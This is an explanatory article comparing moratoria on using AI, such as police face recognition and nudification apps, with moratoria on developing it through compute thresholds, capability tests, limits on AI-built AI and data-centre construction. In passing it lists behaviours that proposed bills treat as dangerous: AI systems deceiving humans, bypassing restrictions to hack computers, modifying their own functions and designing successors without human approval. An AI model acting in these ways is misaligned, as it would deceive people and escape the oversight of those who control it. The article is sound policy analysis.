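# Moratoria on using AI and moratoria on developing it

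## Two kinds of pause and the stage of AI each one stops

A moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) suspends some activity involving AI, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A use moratorium suspends one application of AI, such as recognising faces in a public square, regardless of the model or software involved, while a development moratorium suspends work on more capable AI for any purpose. The United Nations human rights office asked governments for a use moratorium in 2021, after several cities had stopped their own agencies from using face recognition. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI companies for a development moratorium of at least six months, and in October 2025 the signatories of another statement asked for one with no end date.

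The two kinds interrupt the life of an AI system at different points, and much of what separates them in practice follows from that.

### From chips to a use

Building an AI system starts with hardware. Chipmakers produce processors that do very many simple calculations at once, and companies install thousands of them in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling. There a developer trains a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. A language model starts with random weights, so it predicts text badly. The training software gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the predictions are good enough for the model to answer questions and write programs.

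Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per word-piece of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word-pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This number is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. Regulators can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A training halt is the part of a development moratorium that forbids training runs above a stated limit. It mainly targets frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

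When training ends, the model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than training needed. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, while others publish it for anyone to download. A bank, hospital or police force puts the model to a particular use only after its release, and thousands of such organizations may use the same model.

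A development moratorium applies at the training stage, or earlier if it also covers chips and data centres. People can keep using existing models, but developers cannot train the next generation. A use moratorium applies at the last stage, when the software would be run. An agency may already have the software installed on its computers, but it must not run it. The two kinds of moratorium also cover mostly different systems. Face-recognition software is small and specialised, and training it takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a frontier model, so a halt on frontier training would not affect it.

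### Bans and slowdowns

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no set date or condition for ending, though a legislature may repeal it.

A slowdown lets the activity continue at a lower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to keep developing AI but take the time needed for adequate safeguards, with outside evaluation of models and closer coordination among companies and governments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly backed the idea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

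A slowdown can be partial. One company or country can begin it alone, and every measure that slows the work adds to the delay. A moratorium needs clearer limits, because each activity is either suspended or allowed. Somebody also has to decide when the suspended activities may resume, and the founding proposals differ most on that decision.

### The 2021 report on the right to privacy

In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (OHCHR, 2021), Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, advised states to match their rules to the danger that each application of AI poses to human rights.

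Bachelet recommended an outright ban on AI applications that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law, such as government social scoring of individuals and systems that sort people into groups on grounds that anti-discrimination law forbids. Safeguards would not help in these cases because the use itself is the violation. For high-risk systems that might become acceptable, she recommended a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards exist, because assessing and addressing risks takes time. Including sale extends the moratorium to suppliers, but Bachelet did not ask anyone to stop research on the technology.

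The main candidate for suspension was remote biometric recognition, the term used by OHCHR, or remote biometric identification, the term used in the European Union's AI Act. Software turns a bodily feature, such as a face, an iris, a voice or a way of walking, into a digital representation and compares it with others in a database. The result is a probability that two representations belong to the same person. "Remote" means that the comparison happens at a distance and without the person's active involvement, for example using a camera on a lamp post.

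OHCHR gave two reasons for concern. The first is that small error rates do large damage at scale. If a system wrongly flags one face in a thousand, a crowd of 100,000 yields about a hundred false alarms, which may fall disproportionately on certain groups. The second is that the technology makes it far easier for a state to identify and follow people through public space, which discourages them from speaking, assembling and moving about freely. Better accuracy addresses the first concern but, if anything, makes the second worse.

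The conditions for lifting the moratorium reflect both concerns. The authorities responsible must demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that the system has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. Bachelet added five requirements from an earlier report on protests to the UN Human Rights Council, the source of a 2020 call for a moratorium on face recognition at peaceful demonstrations that UN News covered in *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*. States would have to:

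- carry out human rights due diligence, meaning a systematic search for possible harms, before deployment and for as long as the tool is in service;
- set up independent oversight, for instance by a data protection authority, and consider requiring that body's permission in advance;
- pass strict laws on collecting, keeping and analysing personal data, face templates included;
- consult the public and disclose how they acquired the technology, who supplied it and how accurate it is;
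- ask private suppliers for due diligence of their own, and have data protection and non-discrimination requirements built into the design.

These are demanding but familiar administrative tasks. The discussion before the recommendations sets a stricter standard, under which remote real-time facial recognition should stay suspended until it is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights". Hardly any police tool could meet that standard, so read literally, it would turn the moratorium into a ban. A government that wanted to comply would need to know which standard applied.

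### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The best-known call for a development moratorium is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the same month as the letter. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

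The demand was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. The signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute added in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call did not extend to the use of systems already on the market. The signatories did not define "more powerful" and gave no compute threshold or test of ability, so a laboratory training a model of roughly GPT-4's size by a better method could not have known whether it had to stop.

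In 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a different demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence with a short preamble. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) dates the release to 22 October, and the statement has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

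The people involved do not agree on what to call this. The text uses the word "prohibition", while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* filed it under "moratorium". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, says it is neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The prohibition counts as a moratorium here because it comes with conditions for ending it. Russell's point still has some force, because many industries may not sell a product until they have shown it to be safe, and nobody describes them as being under a moratorium.

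Definitions of the superintelligence to be prohibited also differ. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble says it must outperform them significantly on "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet Hardin's definition well before it met the preamble's. Under either definition, the signatories targeted a level of ability, whereas the 2023 signatories targeted a class of training runs. A developer cannot tell from a planned run's specifications whether the resulting system will reach that level.

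By September 2026 the institute's leaders were also asking for a halt to recursive self-improvement, a method in which AI systems produce more capable AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all this one. According to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, Volker Türk, the current High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar request. He asked countries to press companies to limit the "use" of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Despite the word "use", this is a proposal for a development moratorium, because it would limit companies' use of AI to make more capable AI. An inspector could check compliance only by looking at work inside the company.

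### Who has to show what

The 2021 report puts the burden of proof on the authority that wants to use the technology. A state can meet most of the conditions without the agreement of any other state, by passing a data protection law, creating an oversight body and publishing accuracy tests. The product already exists, so testers can measure its errors. But the standard is loose, because Bachelet gave no figure at which an accuracy problem stops being significant. An authority that assesses its own cameras also has an interest in the result, which is presumably why the conditions include independent oversight.

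The 2023 letter defines its pause mainly by length. The signatories hoped that laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But the pause could end even if they failed. A laboratory that waited six months, wrote nothing and resumed training would have met the letter's only numerical term while ignoring its purpose.

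The 2025 statement places the burden on nobody in particular. A developer can submit evidence, but it cannot produce a scientific consensus. Scientists would have to agree about a kind of system before anyone was allowed to build it, so their evidence would have to come from theory and weaker models. The signatories did not name a body to declare a consensus or say whose public must consent. Hardin cites a poll that the institute released with the statement, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Such polls could track public buy-in, though this one covers a single country and the statement is not limited to one.

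A moratorium on use under the UN's terms could end in one country while continuing in another. The 2025 prohibition has no obvious way to end except everywhere at once, which makes it much harder both to lift and to maintain.

### Four questions for the comparison

How well either kind of moratorium works depends on who has to comply, whether outsiders can detect a breach, what anyone can do about it afterwards, and what competitors gain from it.

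Breaches of a moratorium on using face recognition can be hard to detect, because passers-by can see cameras in public places but not the software that matches faces. For development, the 2023 signatories asked for a verifiable pause without describing how to verify it, and in 2026 Brakel was still urging states to invest in hardware verification technology for a future agreement between the United States and China. A breach of a use moratorium is also easier to undo, because an agency can switch off a face-recognition system, whereas a finished training run leaves a file of weights that people can copy and run elsewhere.

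Competition seems to make it harder to pause the development of AI than its use. A company that stops training models may fall behind competitors that continue, whereas a city that stops using face recognition loses little to its neighbours. Global Issues reported that Türk asked China and the United States to align their approaches so that their rivalry would not lower standards. Eight days later, according to Aguirre's account of that week at the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

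The proposals differ in who must comply. Bachelet addressed states, which control their own police, and a single city can adopt such a rule for itself. The 2023 signatories needed every key laboratory to take part. The 2025 signatories named no one, but they object to superintelligence no matter who builds it, so one capable developer outside the agreement could be enough to defeat it.

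## How the forbidden act is defined

A moratorium can only work if the people it covers can tell which of their activities it suspends. Drafters of a use moratorium can name a tool, a place, a purpose and a user, because these already exist. A development moratorium covers work whose result nobody has seen, so its drafters rely on something people can measure or recognise beforehand: the amount of computing, an ability the system might show, a kind of research, or the building that houses the machines.

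The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed rules on using AI. They are bans rather than moratoria, but a legislature suspending the same uses for a few years would have to define them in the same way.

### Live face recognition in the EU

Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices. One of them, prohibited since February 2025, is the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, and almost every word of that description narrows the prohibition.

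A publicly accessible space is any physical place, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket. Streets, stations, shops and stadiums count, while prisons and border-control areas do not. "Real-time" means that the system captures a face, compares it and identifies the person without significant delay. The definition includes "limited short delays" so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes, but it sets no maximum delay. If officers run the same comparison later on recorded footage, different provisions apply, which treat the search as high-risk and allow it under conditions.

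The rule covers only law enforcement, by the police or by someone acting for them. It does not apply to a supermarket that checks customers against its own list of shoplifters, though data protection law restricts such checks. The Act does not apply to national security. The rule also bans only use, so a company may still sell live face recognition to a police force. Bachelet's proposed moratorium of 2021 would have stopped such sales as well.

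Police may use the technology where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

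The list of crimes includes terrorism, murder, drug trafficking and environmental crime. Police can use an exception only if their member state has passed a law permitting it. Each deployment also needs an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, limits on time, area and the people sought, and permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

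This rule is fairly clear for a police chief planning an operation, because a lawyer can say in advance whether the deployment is legal. But the exceptions permit the same physical act that the EU otherwise prohibits. To find one missing child in a station, the software has to scan every face that passes the camera, just as it would if the police were monitoring the crowd. The operation's legality depends on the list of people sought and the permission behind it, neither of which a passer-by can see.

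The maximum fine for breaking any Article 5 prohibition is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This formula suits companies better than police forces, which have no turnover. Each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its public authorities, so the Act's heaviest penalty may never apply to the police, the main users this prohibition addresses.

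### AI-made intimate images

Legislators defined the forbidden act differently in a newer ban on AI systems that produce intimate or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus added the provisions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and Jarovsky (2026) quotes them in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. One covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception only where national law recognises a defence.

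The prohibited acts are placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Suppliers break the rule if they offer a system whose intended purpose is to make these images, such as an app advertised for removing clothes from photographs. Suppliers of general image generators also break it if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Suppliers must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making these images, so an advertising agency that gets a nude image by accident from an ordinary prompt has not committed the prohibited act.

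Including suppliers makes the rule easier to enforce, because there are far fewer companies offering image generators than people using them, and a regulator can try the product for itself. Including suppliers also extends a rule about one use to the making of the software, because a regulator may examine design and training. A supplier can comply by filtering training pictures, blocking certain requests or checking the output, and it remains free to build a more capable image model.

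The difficult cases involve models whose weights anyone can download. A developer may publish a model that refuses to produce these images, and a stranger may then train it a little further on pornographic pictures and publish the result. Whether the original developer is responsible depends on whether that extra training counts as a "significant technical modification", a phrase that is open to interpretation. The stranger is more clearly responsible, but would have to be identified. The Act also exempts people from the duties of users if they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore falls mainly under national criminal law, even though this is one of the harms people most associate with such apps.

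The definition of manipulation excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the sexual activity shown, so a photographer can still legally use software to correct the lighting in a nude portrait.

The fines are the same as for face recognition, but Jarovsky points out that the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. A company with €1 billion in turnover could be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with €2 million in turnover up to €140,000. Many dedicated "nudify" apps may come from firms closer in size to the start-up, so the penalty could be weakest for suppliers that have no other business to protect.

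### Training compute

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced two bills that together use all four main ways of defining forbidden development. The first, from March, would stop the construction of data centres. The second, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), combines a temporary pause with permanent bans. It was introduced on 23 September, with a House counterpart from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Neither bill has become law.

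The pause in the September bill applies to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to the bill summary described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. This is a development moratorium whose end depends on administrative steps, so a government could prolong it for years by not hiring staff for the department.

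A developer can check a planned run against such a threshold on paper. Take a model with 400 billion weights, or parameters, and 40 trillion word-pieces, or tokens, of training text. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly ten times the bill's limit. To stay below the limit while training on the same text, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 41 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause would cover models of roughly the size that the 2023 open letter addressed. The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must then test, report and secure the model, but may continue training it.

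Counting is harder in practice than in the example. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text. Developers also continue training after the main run, for example by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, and they may use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. A drafter has to say which of this work counts towards the total, or a developer could divide one project into several runs that each fall below the limit.

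The more serious weakness is that the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Researchers find better ways to arrange a model, select its data and adjust its weights. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. If a level of ability needs C₀ operations today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it needs:

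C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The table applies this to the 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model and the bill's limit of 10²⁵.

| Halving time | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until the same ability fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 16 months |
| 8 months | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 26 months |
| 14 months | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 46 months |

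On the central estimate, a developer could lawfully train a model with this ability a little over two years after the pause began. This would hardly affect a six-month pause, but it could affect one that lasted until scientists reached a consensus.

The table may overstate how much developers confined below a threshold would gain from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured improvement came from methods whose benefits grow with compute, and that progress for small models had been far slower. A pause would also deprive researchers of the large runs they use to test whether an idea works at full size.

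More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Larger training runs also improve performance on these tasks, so the estimate cannot simply replace the halving time in the formula. But if the improvement in methods had sped up by the same factor, a halving time of eight months would become four, and the model in the example would fit under the limit after 13 months.

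A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up. At one halving every eight months, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 5.5 × 10²² after five years. That is less than a fifth of the estimated compute used for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A rule that at first covered a handful of the richest companies would by then cover many universities and small firms, so the regulator would have more places to check.

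### Capability

Defining the forbidden system by what it can do avoids that erosion, because better training methods don't change which capabilities are forbidden. But it is hard to write such a definition so that people can apply it, and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seem to have changed theirs within three weeks.

On 3 September, before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The same day, OpenAI released its model Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. AGI usually means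 AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Under the summary's definition, such a system would already have counted as a superintelligence and been illegal.

The introduced bill sets a higher bar, since a system that only matches people would apparently no longer be covered. Stan describes the bill as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reports that it covers a system that exceeds human ability. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a domain, how many make "most", and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist. Different answers could shift the threshold by several generations of models.

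The bill has a separate criterion for systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory can test this ability directly, so an evaluator would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether the system can break into a computer network or help design a pathogen.

The term "superintelligence" is a poor guide to what the bill would ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, in the week the bill was introduced, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake".

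The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", so that it covers systems before they become superintelligent. These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason counts six. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deployment.

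Reason's main objection is that this covers AI already in use. In their September announcement, the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. Whether current models "greatly" accelerate research is debatable, but the alternative test, the capacity to automate it, has no such qualifier. The sponsors' description is therefore evidence that their bill would make existing products illegal.

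This seems right on the wording that Reason quotes. A court might read the list narrowly and ask in each case whether the trait really could lead to superintelligence, but a company whose staff faced prison terms would be unwise to count on that. Because the bill's verbs include "possess", a business that had downloaded a banned model would be breaking the law by keeping the file. The bill therefore goes well beyond halting development and prohibits holding and using certain software.

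Casar answered a broader version of the objection when the bill appeared. According to Roll Call, he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about possible medical breakthroughs. His statement holds for small or specialised systems, such as software that reads X-rays, but not for a general-purpose model that can also write research code, which is the case Reason raises.

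The penalties make vague wording more dangerous. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to Cappelletti. The sponsors' early summary also included a "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company. It compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations, according to Reason, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to build a banned system.

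Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. That standard fits awkwardly with a ban that defines the forbidden system by its abilities, because developers learn what a model can do by training and testing it. A team starting a large run knows the model might be able to speed up AI research, and by the time tests confirm this, the team has already developed the forbidden system. Careful developers would therefore stay well below any size at which those abilities might appear. The sponsors may well want that, but a clear limit on training would achieve it with less risk of imprisoning people for a wrong guess.

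The bill has also lost some support because part of it is permanent. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people better understand how to regulate and control AI. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the September proposal because its ban was permanent and unilateral. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

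In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate an artificial superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Because it covers deployment and operation as well as development, a company could not avoid the prohibition by training a model abroad and running it in Britain. As in the American bill, though, the scope of the prohibition depends on how officials would recognise a superintelligence.

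ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Such bills rarely become law, partly because Parliament lacks time for them, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel has presented the bill chiefly as a way to make ministers treat superintelligence as a matter of national security and raise the issue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

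### Research on AI that builds AI

A drafter can instead forbid a kind of work. The leading candidate is recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November 2026 Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on social media and then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress. He thought it might attract Republicans. In the interview, he argued against letting such research go on unabated "until we have better control on the situation". That condition makes the proposal closer to a moratorium than to the permanent ban in his September bill.

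When asked how a ban on RSI would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The bill's closest provision is the precursor trait about a system's ability to automate or accelerate AI research. A skinny bill copied from that provision would cover a model that could help with AI research even if its owner used it only to translate contracts.

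A rule on the research itself would have to set a limit somewhere on a scale of AI involvement. At one end, an engineer asks a chatbot to find a bug in a training program. Further along, an AI system proposes experiments and people choose which ones to run. At the far end, the system designs its successor, starts the training run and judges the result without anyone approving the steps. Most people who worry about RSI are thinking of the far end. But METR's estimate suggests that much of the acceleration is already happening earlier on the scale, where software does some of the work and people remain in charge. A ban on only the far end would not affect that acceleration, while a ban on the whole scale would stop AI companies from using ordinary programming tools that are legal everywhere else.

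One workable version would require a person to approve each training run and each significant change to the training method. This improves on the precursor list because a company could follow the rule without guessing what a future model will be able to do. But a company could also comply by having an employee approve a hundred requests a day with little scrutiny. The drafter would have to specify how much the reviewer must understand, which is hard to do in a statute when an AI system has written the code under review.

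Compute thresholds become less effective over time partly because more efficient methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A research rule targets this cause more directly than a threshold does. If AI systems are finding those methods, restricting that work should slow the fall in required compute. The two would probably work better together than separately, though the research rule depends on knowing how a company divides work between its staff and its software.

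### Construction of data centres

Data centres are large, need electricity connections and take a long time to build, so people can see one being built without having to assess a model's abilities. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March, relies on this. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones, including work already under way.

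A site counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if its maximum power capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Buildings on connected land under common control count as one site, so a company cannot avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a 60-megawatt campus into four smaller sites.

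The equipment test is much easier to apply than any definition of superintelligence because an inspector can read the figures from engineering plans. But it also covers computers unrelated to AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. And the power limit does not correspond closely to any compute threshold. A site just under 20 megawatts, filled with chips of the type Nvidia introduced in 2022, could carry out 10²⁵ operations in roughly three weeks. The bill would cover that site only if an official or court decided that it was working "at scale".

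The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed certain laws and expressly terminated it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that they had the consent of affected communities and created union jobs. Most of these conditions concern the industry's economic and local effects. Federal approval is the condition closest to AI safety, but a company could train a model of any size and use it internally before seeking approval to release it.

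An export clause would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale. The ban would cover any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Since the United States does not have those laws either, the clause would probably block these exports to nearly every country, including allies, from the first day.

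Local governments have gone further than Congress, at least in stopping particular projects. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). These measures regulate land use, and a voter who supported one may have had no opinion on frontier models.

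Data centres are a visible but inexact proxy for training. The same data centre can train a new model and answer customers' questions with an old one, so a construction moratorium restricts use as well as development. Existing sites could continue to train models of any size. A company short of computers could move some from serving customers to research, and better methods would let it do more each year with the same machines. The moratorium would limit only growth in the total supply of computing. That would matter a good deal over several years but very little in the first few months, when a training halt is supposed to have its effect.

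The U.S. Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, and would require quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The reports would have to include water use, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and greenhouse gas emissions. They would not have to cover which models a centre trains or how much compute it uses to train them.

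## Who must comply, and what one refusal costs

Most American laws against face recognition apply only to a city's own agencies or its police. A complete moratorium on its use would also have to cover state and national police, private businesses, landlords and the companies that sell the software. A moratorium on development needs far fewer parties to comply, but a single refusal can do much more damage.

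### City agencies and the police

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies performing law enforcement functions in the United States in June 2018. Very few of them are banned from using face recognition. About 18 cities had banned police use of it by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The push for bans then stalled, and New Orleans overturned its ban in July 2022.

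Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* reports that by May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, had counted police bans in 21 cities or counties and in Vermont. The group's newer *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states, but it includes laws that only set conditions on use, so the current number of local police bans is probably a little over 20. If each binds one police force, they cover about one agency in 800. They cover a larger share of residents, because San Francisco and Boston have bans.

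Some of these rules are easy to reverse. A former mayor of Syracuse, New York, issued an executive order in 2020 that barred the city government from using face recognition. The order is still in force, but a later mayor could undo it with another order, according to the local news site Central Current.

A city also has no authority to stop national agencies from using facial recognition. Central Current describes reports that Department of Homeland Security agents scan people's faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Congress has passed no law regulating the technology, as Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) explains. City police may also ask an outside agency to run a search for them, so the digital rights group EFF advises cities to ban using other agencies' results too.

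### Shops, landlords and New York's 2026 bills

San Francisco's ban did not cover private users, so landlords there could still install face recognition, according to the Policing Project's *The growing world of face recognition legislation* (2019). New York City councilmembers are trying to restrict private users first, and introduced two bills in January 2026. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four more bills that state legislators are considering.

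| Bill | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|
| City: Int 213 | Shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public |
| City: Int 428 | Owners of apartment buildings |
| State: S5609 / A1045 | Law enforcement |
| State: S8223 / A6363 | Landlords |
| State: S8004 / A6211 | Businesses open to the public |
| State: S9643 / A6720 | Schools |

The business bill, Int 213, has come furthest in the city. By mid-August it had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, according to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*. Council Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it. On 13 November the campaign group S.T.O.P. was still calling on the council to pass such a ban.

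Int 213 would forbid businesses from identifying or verifying customers by face, iris, voice, fingerprint or gait. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026) also mentions a written consent requirement, so it is unclear whether a shop could still scan a customer who had agreed. The landlord bill would ban installing, activating or using a system that identifies tenants or their guests, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026).

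These bills would bind tens of thousands of shops, restaurants and venues, plus the owners of apartment buildings, instead of a single city government. Many have reasons to resist. Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance* reports that at a council hearing in March, retailers' representatives argued that the software helps staff spot repeat thieves, and landlords argued that a key fob is easier to copy than a face. City inspectors could hardly check every shop, so it makes sense that Int 213 would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation.

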